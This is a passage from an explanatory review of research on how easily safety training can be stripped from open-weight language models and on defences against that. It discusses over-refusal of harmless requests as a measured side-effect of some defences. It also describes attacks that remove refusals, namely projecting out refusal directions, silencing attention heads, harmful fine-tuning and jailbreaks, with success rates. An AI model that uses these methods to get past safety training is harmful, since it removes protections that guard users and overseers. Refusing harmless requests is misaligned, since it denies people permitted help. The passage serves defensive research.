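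In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion to the studies of single directions. They studied whether any subspace (the set of all combinations of some group of directions) is specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 billion to 7 billion weights. They started from the directions in which post-training had changed the weights most. Then they fine-tuned the models on mathematics with some harmful examples mixed in, and removed the part of the resulting weight changes that lay along those directions.

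Removing the directions reduced harmfulness and skill in mathematics together. If the directions had been specific to safety, harmfulness should have fallen faster. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate and did less damage to skill in mathematics. In some models, internal activity differed more between two collections of harmful prompts than between harmful and mathematical prompts. The researchers conclude that safety is deeply entangled with general learning.

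The two bodies of work conflict less than their titles suggest. Ponkshe and colleagues studied the directions that account for most of the change in the weights or most of the variation in activity. Those directions are likely to be important for everything the model does, like the top-ranked weights in Wei's experiment. A direction that controls whether the model refuses could account for too little of the total variation to be among them. Their results are a good reason to doubt defences that try to protect safety by blocking changes to a large region of the weights. They don't show that removing refusal must damage ability, and the projection experiments show that it often doesn't.

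All of these models had ordinary post-training. Researchers have separately run projection tests on models with safety pretraining and trained models specifically to withstand projection.

### Models trimmed for speed

Developers also leave out parts of a model to make it run faster on phones and in cars. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) examined how this affects LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. Its image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers over 24 layers, and a language model with 7 billion weights reads those numbers together with the user's text. The language model normally receives the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer. The researchers used the output of earlier layers instead, which saves computing.

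When harmful written requests were paired with harmless pictures, the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over all the exit layers, was 64.6%, 50.6% and 62.7% on three sets of requests. The rates were highest for exits from the first eight layers, at 75.4%, 53.8% and 83.3%.

The researchers then retrained the language model by reinforcement learning, feeding it the output of the earlier layers and leaving the encoder unchanged. The average ASR on the three test sets fell to 38.0%, 10.5% and 42.4%. Average accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures barely changed, going from 48.7% to 48.2%. By the paper's own numbers, safety improved greatly, but the model still gave many harmful replies on two of the test sets. TechRadar's *Researchers find a way to address the problem of AI forgetting* nevertheless reported that the retrained model consistently refused to give unsafe answers.

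Some of the improvement may not be ordinary refusal. One retrained model answered a request for bomb instructions by saying it was not sure what the user was asking. The scoring could also understate safety. The classifier that judged the replies marked one as unsafe for claiming to be able to make a bomb, though the reply gave no instructions.

In TechRadar's report, the senior author, Amit Roy-Chowdhury, describes some of the skipped layers as essential for preventing unsafe outputs. Those layers probably didn't contain a safety mechanism, because they process only the picture, and the harmful part of each request was in the text. The paper more plausibly attributes the failed refusals to a mismatch between two parts of the system. Safety training had used the output of one particular layer, and the language model reacted differently to a kind of input it had not received in training, even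 though the weights that produce refusals had not changed.

The mismatch also reduced ability. Before retraining, accuracy on questions about pictures was 74.1% for exits from the last eight layers and 24.8% for exits from the first eight. Few developers would therefore want to use the settings with the worst safety. The late exits are the more realistic worry, because with them the model still answered questions about pictures fairly well, and the ASR was around 50% on all three test sets.

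### Reasoning and model size

A stronger claim is that nobody could remove safety from very large models without ruining their reasoning. If that were true, the ease of removing safety from small chat models would be weak evidence about the models that matter most.

The best evidence that removing refusal can also reduce ability comes from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four of them, with 7 billion to 20 billion weights, in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* Projecting out a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of the original score, a much larger drop than those Arditi had reported a year earlier.

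The chain of thought accounts for at least part of the difference in reliability. A reasoning model can decide whether to refuse while it thinks, whereas an ordinary chat model has to decide before it writes its first word. In one of the models, one opening sentence always led to refusal, while another with nearly the same meaning almost always led to compliance. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the written reasoning contributed in a model with 8 billion weights. Steering the internal activity reversed 39% of refusals when the original chain of thought stayed in place, and 94% when the model wrote a new one under steering. So the written reasoning works as a backup only until steering affects it too, and an owner who controls the whole model can make sure that happens.

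The loss of reasoning ability is harder to interpret. Refusal and reasoning may share features, or a slight disturbance may be enough to cause an error somewhere in a chain of thought that may run to thousands of tokens. A comparison with random directions on the same long tasks would separate these explanations. The choice of direction could also matter here, as it did for TruthfulQA.

Yan and colleagues found signs that safety and reasoning share neurons, but the link they describe does little to protect safety. Turning on the thinking mode of Qwen3-32B raised its accuracy in mathematics from 11.7% to 42.9%, and its rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 23.1%. Across eight models with up to about 47 billion weights, fine-tuning on GSM8K raised the rate of harmful answers by about 5 points on average. When the researchers trained the models to copy text from the same kind of questions instead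 of solving them, the rate barely changed. Reasoning improved while safety declined, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a model could not have one without the other.

Training safety into a model need not reduce its reasoning ability much either. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B for safety on answers the models had generated themselves. Average harmfulness fell from 17.4 to 3.0 in the smaller model and from 19.7 to 5.6 in the larger, on a scale where 100 means every response was harmful. Average reasoning scores went from 82.6 to 82.1 and from 82.7 to 82.9, respectively. These results count against the idea that safety and reasoning inevitably interfere with each other at those sizes, though they don't test removal.

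If the claim is right, removal should reduce ability more as models grow. In the Qwen 2.5 family, Wollschläger and colleagues found that the loss grew much less with size when they chose the direction more carefully. Projecting out the older kind of direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.6 points at 1.5 billion weights, 3.0 at 3 billion, 4.4 at 7 billion and 7.5 at 14 billion. With the trained direction, the losses were 2.5, 2.7, 3.1 and 2.9 points. In Arditi's study, the models with 70 billion weights or more lost almost nothing on GSM8K. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and safety, and reports that the larger models in most open families were more vulnerable to attack. Those findings don't address separability, but they give no support to the idea that size protects safety.

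The largest model in these removal studies had 72 billion weights and was a chat model from before long reasoning became widespread. The largest reasoning model that researchers scored on reasoning tests after projection had 20 billion. Three of the four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested had learned their reasoning from much larger ones, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion weights and Qwen3-235B with 235 billion. None of these studies removed refusal from either of these larger models.

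## Training that spreads safety across attention heads

If safety is easy to remove because it depends on a few components, a developer could try to train the model to spread safety across many. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with attention heads in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*.

The researchers began with four chat models of 7 billion or 8 billion weights: Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen and Qwen2. The first three have 1,024 attention heads each and Qwen2 has 784. For each of 50 harmful prompts, the researchers ranked the heads by how much they contributed to refusal, silenced the top ones, and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to judge whether the reply was harmful. Silencing a moderate number of heads made harmful replies much more common. Llama-3, for example, normally refused to explain how to poison someone's food, but complied when 50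 heads, about 5% of its total, were silenced. Mostly the same heads ranked near the top for every prompt, and most were in the middle and upper layers.

Huang and colleagues believe that jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training, work by bypassing these heads. The eight heads that contributed most to refusal did contribute less in total when the request came as a jailbreak. But the researchers measured contributions along the model's refusal direction, where activity should be lower whenever a refusal fails. The lower contributions may therefore be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

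### Training with heads missing at random

Their remedy, Attention Head-level Dropout (AHD), adapts dropout, a much older technique. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) switched off each unit of a network with probability 0.5 on every training example, so that no unit could rely on particular others. In *Scheduled DropHead*, Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020) switched off whole attention heads while training models for translation and text classification.

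AHD does this only while the model trains on safety data. Huang and colleagues gave each chat model 256 harmful instructions and collected its replies, then did the same with harmless instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca. The models then trained on their own replies. For the safety examples, each training step went as follows:

1. Every layer draws a random on-off mask over its heads. Each head stays on with probability 1 − β, where β is the dropout rate. A head that is off contributes nothing at any token.
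2. The layer multiplies the output of the surviving heads by 1/(1 − β).
3. The model predicts the reply with the heads it has left, and training adjusts the weights to make that reply more probable.

The harmless examples used no mask, to protect ordinary ability. The combined loss was

L = 0.2 × L(safety, β = 0.5) + 0.8 × L(harmless, β = 0)

where each L on the right is the usual average of −log p over the tokens of the replies. After training, the mask is switched off and every head works at its normal strength.

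In a layer with 32 heads, the paper's drop rate of 0.5 leaves 16 heads active on average, and between 11 and 21 about 95% of the time. Each active head's output is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. A head that normally contributes 1 therefore contributes 2 half of the time and 0 the other half, which averages 1. As a result, later layers receive about the same total in training as in use.

The average push towards refusal stays the same, but the push varies more between training steps when fewer heads contribute to it. If n heads contribute equally to a push of total size S, then at a dropout rate of 0.5 the push has an average of S and a standard deviation of S/√n. With one head, the push is 0 in half of the training steps and 2S in the rest. With 16 heads, the standard deviation is S/4, and the push is 0 about once in 65,000 steps.

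The loss makes this variation costly. If a missing head lowers the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises by 2.2, whereas a doubled push that raises it from 0.9 to 0.99 saves only about 0.1. Training can reduce the loss by spreading the push over more heads. (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's removal of neurons has a similar aim, but it isn't random.)

In earlier research, dropout had only partly spread work across heads. When Zhou, Ge and colleagues removed the most important head from the part of a translation model that connects the translation to the source text, the quality score fell by 1.05 points in the ordinary model and by 0.70 in the model trained with their full method. They also warned that a few heads may already dominate by the end of pretraining, which would limit what dropout can do later. That warning applies to AHD, because Huang and colleagues lacked the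 original training data and had to start from finished chat models. They chose a high dropout rate to force the model to spread work across more heads, and report that rates of 0.1 or 0.3 could cause overfitting and a notable loss of utility.

### Fewer successful attacks, with no matched control

Huang and colleagues tested the models with four automated jailbreak methods. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for the original model and then for the model trained with AHD.

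| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen2 | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

The models lost little utility. On MMLU, Llama-3's score fell from 65.0% to 63.8%, while Qwen2's rose from 69.9% to 70.0%. Scores on GSM8K fell by 1.6 points for Llama-2 and by less than half a point for the other models. The largest loss on any of the seven tests was 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on school science. The researchers could not tell whether such losses came from dropout or from the narrow range of harmless training data.

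The models didn't become safer by refusing everything, either. On a set of harmless requests chosen to provoke refusals, over-refusal rose from 79.1% to 81.1% in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the other three. (Three of the four models were already refusing more than half of these harmless requests.)

The drops in ASR are very large, but spreading safety across heads may not have caused them. The models trained with heads missing, but they also made ten passes over extra safety examples, and Huang and colleagues report no model trained on the same examples without dropout. There is some reason to think dropout mattered, because the replies in the training data were the model's own. An intact model would already have assigned them high probability and had little to learn from them. The matched control would take little compute, and without it nobody can say how much of the improvement came from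 dropout.

The trained models lost safety much more gradually when the researchers disabled their top-ranked heads, which is the direct evidence that safety had spread across heads. But this test closely resembles the training. A model trained to refuse with half of its heads missing should still refuse with 5% missing. It might do so by using more heads, or by having learned to refuse on a weaker signal from the same ones.

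The measurements also have limits. With 50 prompts, one changed verdict moves the rate by two points, which matters much more for small effects than for large ones. The only judge was automatic and checked for harmful content, so it could count gibberish as safe. Replies became very short or incoherent once about 200 heads were silenced. With 100 heads silenced, 4% of Qwen's replies began by saying it was not sure what the user meant. This rose to 36% with 150 heads silenced and 46% with 200. The researchers interpreted this as confusion rather than a recovery of safety. The early part of the curve is therefore much more informative than the later part.

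Huang and colleagues also did not test whether the added safety survives fine-tuning or projection. Projection could still remove refusal if the heads that share it all contribute to one direction. The researchers computed a new refusal direction for each trained model and used it to rank the model's heads, so such directions still existed after AHD.

### Do a few heads carry refusal?

The case for AHD depends on the claim that safety is concentrated in a few attention heads, which Zhou, Yu and colleagues made earlier in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024). They disabled each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2 7B one at a time, and most made almost no difference. But disabling just the highest-scoring head for each request raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 64%, with little effect on ordinary tests.

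*SafeEvo* (2026) provides more recent support from models that had only been pretrained. Silencing a small set of components linked to refusal left refusal rates between 0% and 0.63%. For comparison, the experiment also silenced the same proportion of random components, a control that Huang and colleagues do not report for attention heads.

By contrast, Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, silenced up to 20 heads in each of three chat models, choosing the heads with the most attention on the system prompt. Of the 39 to 50 refusals tested per model, at most one turned into compliance.

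Differences in method could explain much of the disagreement. A head may attend closely to the system prompt but have little to do with refusal, and 20 heads is fewer than the 50 in the Llama-3 example. How researchers disable a head also matters. In the experiment behind the 64%, the head kept running but gave equal attention to all earlier tokens. When Zhou, Yu and colleagues instead shrank the heads' output to almost nothing, using up to five heads chosen for a whole set of requests, the ASR rose by at most three points, compared with 58 to 72 points for the first method. The two methods also gave almost entirely different lists of the ten most important heads.

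A head with blurred attention still writes something to the residual stream, and later layers may process it as a normal signal. A large effect may therefore come from the wrong information as well as the loss of the right information, so the claim that safety depends on a head means something different in each experiment.

Researchers also disagree about where the important heads are. Yan and colleagues found the most influential refusal heads in the lower layers, while Huang's team found them mostly in the middle and upper layers. Yan's team looked for heads that attend to an empty reasoning section before the answer, and Huang's looked for heads whose output lies along the refusal direction. Both findings could be right if lower heads gather information that higher heads turn into a refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) also identified a small fraction of heads in reasoning models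 whose contributions are strongly associated with less refusal.

Post-training may put most of a model's safety outside its attention heads. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from two safety-trained models into versions without that training. They tested 30 requests from each of three sets, all of which the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. In one pair, copying the MLP weights restored 19, 17 and 27 refusals, while copying the attention weights restored 5, 2 and 10. In the other pair, the MLP weights restored 21, 4 and 17, and the attention weights restored 5, 0 and 0. The MLP weights in one block of four layers, roughly a third of the way through the network, had the largest effect of any block when copied alone. Copying more blocks sometimes reduced refusal.

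An experiment by Zhou, Yu and colleagues fits this result. They restored a chat model's attention weights to their values from before post-training, and the model stayed nearly as safe. Post-training may change the heads little and instead teach the MLPs to turn information from the heads into a refusal. A head could then be necessary for refusal even if safety training hardly changed it. AHD, whose loss covers the whole model, may also have worked partly by changing the MLPs.

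### Compensation for missing heads

Refusal could also survive the loss of important heads because other components make up for them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied such compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. When they removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more, and some late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, so some redundancy evidently develops without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but incomplete compensation for single heads, mostly in later layers.

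Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give an example of backup heads in GPT-2 small, an early and much smaller model. The model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. Three heads contribute much to choosing "Mary", yet removing all three lowered the margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight other heads act as backups. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

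Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that such backups were active all along, opposing the main signal, rather than spares that start working when something breaks. Suppose a main component adds 10 to an answer's score and a second component subtracts 4 in response. Removing the main component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. The score would fall by the same amount if an idle spare began to contribute 4.

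To separate the two explanations, they weakened the main signal in steps while four models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights judged statements true or false. A spare should do nothing until the signal drops below some level, whereas a counterweight should change in proportion:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is a component's contribution to the right answer, and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main signal. The strength of that signal, λ, is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The slope γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues also found that all seven heads that followed this rule in the GPT-2 circuit were counterweights. The joint removals by Gong and colleagues are inconclusive on this point, because a counterweight can support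 the right answer once the main signal is gone.

None of these four studies of compensation tested refusal. If compensation works the same way for refusal, disabling heads one at a time will make safety look more concentrated than it is, because a head with good backups will seem unimportant. McGrath and colleagues warn against that inference. But compensation has limits, since silencing enough top-ranked heads in Huang's original models stopped them from refusing, despite any backups they had.

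## Training objectives that act on internal features

Head dropout can spread refusal over more heads while leaving them all contributing to one direction. Researchers have therefore tried training objectives that act on the internal features directly. Most of these methods disrupt refusal during training, for example by removing the refusal direction or simulating a fine-tuning attack, so that the loss falls only if the model still refuses.

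A model can also lower a loss like this by refusing everything. Blanket refusal doesn't require the features that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so removing those features won't prevent it. Each method therefore needs a second part that keeps the model helpful, and some results that look strong come from models in which that part was too weak.

### Refusing with the refusal direction removed

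In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) first ran four kinds of jailbreak against three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They found that successful jailbreaks tended to move the model's activity in the opposite direction to refusal. When they reset the activity along the refusal direction to its usual level for plainly worded harmful requests, most of the jailbreaks stopped working. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than Huang's measurements of attention heads, which didn't establish it. It isn't conclusive, because raising activity along that direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, as Arditi's team had found.

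Their training method, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction while the model is learning to refuse. Its loss is

L = q × L(refusal, direction removed) + (1 − q) × L(refusal, intact) + L(harmless, intact)

Each L on the right is the usual average of −log p, and q is the chance that a training step removes the direction. Suppose the model gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 0.9 with the direction and 0.05 without it. The two losses are 0.11 and 3.0, so the second case drives nearly all the change in the weights. The model can reduce that loss only by basing its refusal on something other than the direction. The direction shifts as the weights change, so the researchers update it every four steps. After training, the model runs without the direction being removed.

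The table shows the ASR, in per cent, when the researchers removed the refusal direction from each finished model.

| Model | Original | Trained on refusals only | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

The middle column shows the results of training on the same examples without the removal, the kind of control that the head-dropout experiments lacked. In Llama-3 and Mistral, most of the improvement came from the removal. ReFAT also helped against jailbreaks. An attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt succeeded 29.9% of the time against the original Llama-3, 29.1% after ordinary refusal training and 11.5% after ReFAT. Some jailbreaks still worked, often by leading the model to answer in another language or in slang. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.7 points. ReFAT required little extra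 computing, with about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning.

The removal test switched off the same kind of feature that the models were trained to work without. A model's owner who wanted to remove the refusals could look for whatever had replaced that feature.

### Learning to refuse again

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to anticipate that second search. A fail-closed system denies access when one of its parts breaks, and they argue that current models do the reverse, since losing one direction is enough to make them comply. Their method trains the model in rounds. Each round identifies the direction that refusal currently depends on, adds it to a list, and trains the model to refuse with every direction on the list removed. After k rounds the loss is

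L = L(refusal, all k directions removed) + λ × KL(original model, new model)

The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, and it is zero when they match. Here it compares the two models' predictions on harmless requests, with nothing removed, so training penalizes the new model for treating those requests differently. Gemma 2 2B complied with only 40.8% of harmless requests when the weight λ was 0, and with 94.5% at the highest setting.

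Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds on five chat models with 2 billion to 14 billion weights. Across six kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from about 28% to 1.6%. Four competing methods reached between 2.1% and 11.1%, and the new method's lead over the best of them was not statistically significant. The new method kept the models more helpful, with 88.5% compliance on harmless requests compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for the competing methods. Llama-2 7B was an exception, as its compliance with harmless but risky-sounding requests fell from 72% to 46%. One jailbreak still succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma 2 9B.

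Projecting out all ten directions raised Llama-3 8B's ASR from 0% to only 1%. In a variant trained by removing just the newest direction in each round, the same test raised the ASR to 97%. Both versions had learned several directions that affected refusal, but only the first had learned to refuse without them. This is good evidence that, for refusal to be durable, training has to remove all the directions found so far at once.

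The mechanism the model uses instead is less clear. The first five directions were two to three times as active on harmful requests as on harmless ones. Jailbreaks weakened them by 10% to 58%, but no attack suppressed all five. The last five were hardly active. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds taught the model to refuse through some nonlinear mechanism that a search for directions cannot detect. If they are right, the test can no longer detect part of the refusal mechanism. The 1% figure also covers only directions found during training, and a new search of the finished model might find better ones.

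### Resisting disturbed activity

Latent adversarial training doesn't choose in advance which feature to disturb. At each step, an automated adversary looks for the change to the model's internal activity that would do most harm, and the model trains to behave well despite it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version. For each harmful request they had a refusal and a harmful answer, and each step had two parts:

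1. The adversary finds a disturbance δ, no longer than a limit ε, that makes −log p(harmful answer | h + δ) as small as possible.
2. Training adjusts the weights to make −log p(refusal | h + δ) smaller.

The training disturbed the model's internal activations at four layers spaced through the network, applied a similar disturbance to the input, and included ordinary conversations to protect helpfulness. In Llama-3 8B, jailbreaks that start the model's answer for it succeeded 48.8% of the time before this training and 6.8% afterwards, compared with 13.5% after ordinary refusal training. Compliance with harmless requests stayed at 99.8%, but MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The automatic judge sometimes marked harmless replies as successful attacks, so the true success rates may be lower.

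In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that training against internal disturbances concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although they had expected it to spread refusal more widely. They trained Llama-2 7B with an earlier version of the method, in which the adversary tries to disrupt the right answer instead of producing a particular harmful one. In the trained model, the top two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the difference in activity between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the original. With the refusal direction projected out, the trained model refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original 20.4%, a gap that could be chance. A model trained with disturbances only to its input did better, refusing 38.1%.

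Yu and colleagues also tested a Llama-3 model that Sheshadri's team released. With the refusal direction removed, its attack success rate was 45.0%, slightly lower than the original model's 53.3% but much higher than ReFAT's 10.4%.

One possible explanation is that the adversary's disturbance is limited to length ε, so a model can resist it by strengthening its refusal signal along the same direction. A stronger signal gives no protection against projection, which removes that direction completely. Training a model to resist small disturbances in every direction doesn't reliably make it robust to this removal.

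### Varying how refusals begin

The methods so far train against the consequences of refusal becoming concentrated, without addressing the cause. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces part of that cause to the wording of the training examples, where many refusals start with "I'm sorry" or "I can't".

The argument follows from the ordinary loss on the first word of the answer. Each possible word r has its own list of numbers, w(r), which the model compares with the final residual stream to decide how probable that word is. To make r more probable, the loss pushes the final residual stream in the direction

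w(r) − (average of w over all words, weighted by their current probabilities)

If every refusal in the data starts with "I", the first term is identical for every harmful request, whether about poison or fraud. The pushes then point in mostly the same direction, and the model learns one shared shift in activity.

Labunets measures the concentration with a quantity called stable rank, which is 1 when all the variation lies along one direction and rises as more directions share it. For the first words of refusals, stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common word. It is 2 for a dataset in which half of the refusals begin with "I", and 16 for one with 16 equally common openings. Stable rank is much lower inside the model, at only about 1 to 3 for the activity behind refusals in OLMo-2 1B, an open model whose developers also released its intermediate versions.

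Labunets tested the idea by fine-tuning that model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 opening words. Each run stopped once the model refused at least 60% of the questions, to make the versions comparable. With more opening words, the stable rank rose and projecting out one direction removed fewer refusals.

This protection would take very little effort to add, since it changes only the training text. But the experiment used one small model, a short training run and artificial refusals, and it tested the removal of only one direction. Varied refusals in a dataset also don't necessarily mean that an existing model's refusals are varied. The reference answers in one collection of harmful requests started in many ways, but OLMo-2's refusals of the same requests started in far fewer. Labunets describes varied refusals as "unlikely a complete defense".

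### Rehearsing fine-tuning

An owner can also remove refusals by fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put that threat into the training loop. Their method, TAR, repeats these steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the current model for up to 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become.
3. Adjust the original model so that a copy attacked in the same way would be safer.

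The loss is

L = λ × (average over simulated attacks of L(safety, attacked copy)) + L(keep)

For step 3, TAR works out which change would make the attacked copy safer and applies that change to the original. This shortcut avoids tracing the effect of each weight through the whole simulated attack, which the exact calculation would require. The second term, L(keep), protects ordinary ability. It combines the usual next-token loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's residual stream and its starting value, which penalizes every shift in the model's internal features on that text.

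When the aim was to make a model lose dangerous knowledge, success depended heavily on the choice of safety loss. Training the model to maximize the attacker's own training loss disrupted only the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered. Rewarding the attacked copy of the model for being uncertain about the next token worked throughout the simulated attack.

The original Llama-3 8B answered 70.5% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. After TAR, it scored 28.1%, and it averaged 35.2% across 26 different fine-tuning attacks. Some attacks that differed from the ones rehearsed in training raised the score above that average. The model trained with the best competing method scored 61.3% after attack. TAR also reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across versions for biology, chemistry and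 computer security.

TAR did much less for refusal. After harmful fine-tuning, the average ASR was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues call its benign capabilities "largely preserved", which seems generous for such a drop alongside an 8.6-point reduction in ASR.

A later test suggests that TAR can reduce a model's general ability even more. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trained their own TAR version of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using shorter simulated attacks than Tamirisa's team. It scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the original. Under projection, its ASR on one set of requests rose from 5% to 26%. That was well below the original's 85%, even though TAR's simulated attacks had not included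 projection. Both figures count a request as answered if any of 96 attempts succeeded, so they overstate the success rate of a single attempt.

Kuo and colleagues then built ART, a training objective that does account for projection. It simulates the removal of a refusal direction and trains the model to assign harmful answers a low probability afterwards. In a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, ART reduced the attack success rate (ASR) under projection from 93% to 49%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%.

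In the larger Llama model, ART lowered the attack success rate (ASR) under projection from 99.0% to 65.0%, but it had almost no effect on the ASR after harmful fine-tuning, which was 76.6% without ART and 76.8% with it. Combining TAR and ART lowered the ASR to 43.0% after fine-tuning and 67.0% under projection. A model can therefore resist one kind of change but not another, so developers have to train and test for each.

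### Matching the averages: a detailed case

In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) ran the most careful test so far of whether an objective of this kind spreads refusal. They start from a theorem that if harmful and harmless prompts produce the same average activity, no linear probe can tell them apart better than chance. Training that pulls the two averages together might therefore leave no single direction for a projection to remove.

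The penalty for the gap between the averages is

L(mean) = (1/N) × sum over the N layers of ‖μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)‖₁

Here μ is the average activity for each group of prompts in the current batch, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. For averages of (3, 1) and (1, 2), the result is 2 + 1 = 3. The penalty does not measure the model's answers, and a model could satisfy it by treating all prompts alike, which would make selective refusal impossible.

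A second term guards against that by distillation, which means training one model to copy another's predictions. The frozen original model is the teacher:

L(distillation) = KL(teacher's next-token probabilities, student's next-token probabilities)

The comparison takes place at the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins. Suppose the teacher gives a refusal a 2% chance on some harmless prompt and the student gives it 50%. Counting only those two outcomes, the divergence is about 0.6. The full loss is

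L = L(answers) + 10 × L(mean) + 100 × L(distillation)

so this one disagreement would add about 60. L(answers) is the ordinary loss on the original model's own replies. Some versions also included a penalty on differences in covariance, which describes how the numbers in the residual stream vary together.

Merchan and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 566 harmful and 566 harmless prompts, and tested each version on 500 of each. They then projected out directions one at a time, up to 20. The last column of the table gives the number of directions projected out when the whole 95% confidence interval for refusal of harmful requests was below 30%. The other columns give the percentage of prompts refused before any projection.

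| Training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 98.2 | 7.8 | 4 |
| Answers only | 98.6 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Distillation | 97.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Means | 92.6 | 13.8 | More than 20 |
| Means and distillation | 95.2 | 3.6 | 11 |
| Covariances and distillation | 96.4 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Means and covariances | 93.0 | 52.8 | 11 |
| ReFAT, one pass | 100.0 | 23.8 | 9 |
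| ReFAT, three passes | 100.0 | 21.2 | 12 |

On these figures, matching the means with distillation seems to have worked. The number of directions rose from 4 to 11, the model refused fewer harmless requests than before, and its MMLU score was 45.7%, compared with 45.8% for the original model. The controls rule out distillation and extra training on answers as explanations for the gain, and they show that covariance matching wasn't needed for it.

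However, the gain depended on which layers the researchers included. Following earlier work, their main test took directions only from the first 80% of the model's layers. When they considered every layer, the trained model fell below the threshold after three directions, while the original had not after 20. This comparison slightly exaggerates the reversal, because the original's observed refusal rate had already dropped below 30% after two directions and only the top of its confidence interval stayed above. But the trained model also did worse on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. Averaged over 0 to 20 directions, the gap between refusals of harmful and harmless requests was about 23 points in the original model and 6 in the trained one.

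The second and third directions came from the final layers, which the main test didn't cover. The training had apparently shifted the information that refusal depends on towards those layers.

The trained model did worse than the original in two further checks. When the researchers optimised four directions against each finished model, refusal fell to 22.2% in the trained model and 31.2% in the original. When they repeated the training on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the trained version needed only one direction, compared with two for the original. The trained model did better on a mixture of prompts from other collections, where it took eight of the directions from the main test to bring it below the threshold, compared with one for the original. But that test had the same restriction on layers as the main test, so it shows only that the result carries over to other prompts. The researchers also trained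 each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

### The cost in harmless refusals

The two versions in the table that matched the means without distillation show that over-refusal can be mistaken for durability. One needed more than 20 directions but already refused 13.8% of harmless requests, while the other needed 11 and refused 52.8%. A developer who tested only harmful requests would have preferred either version to the original.

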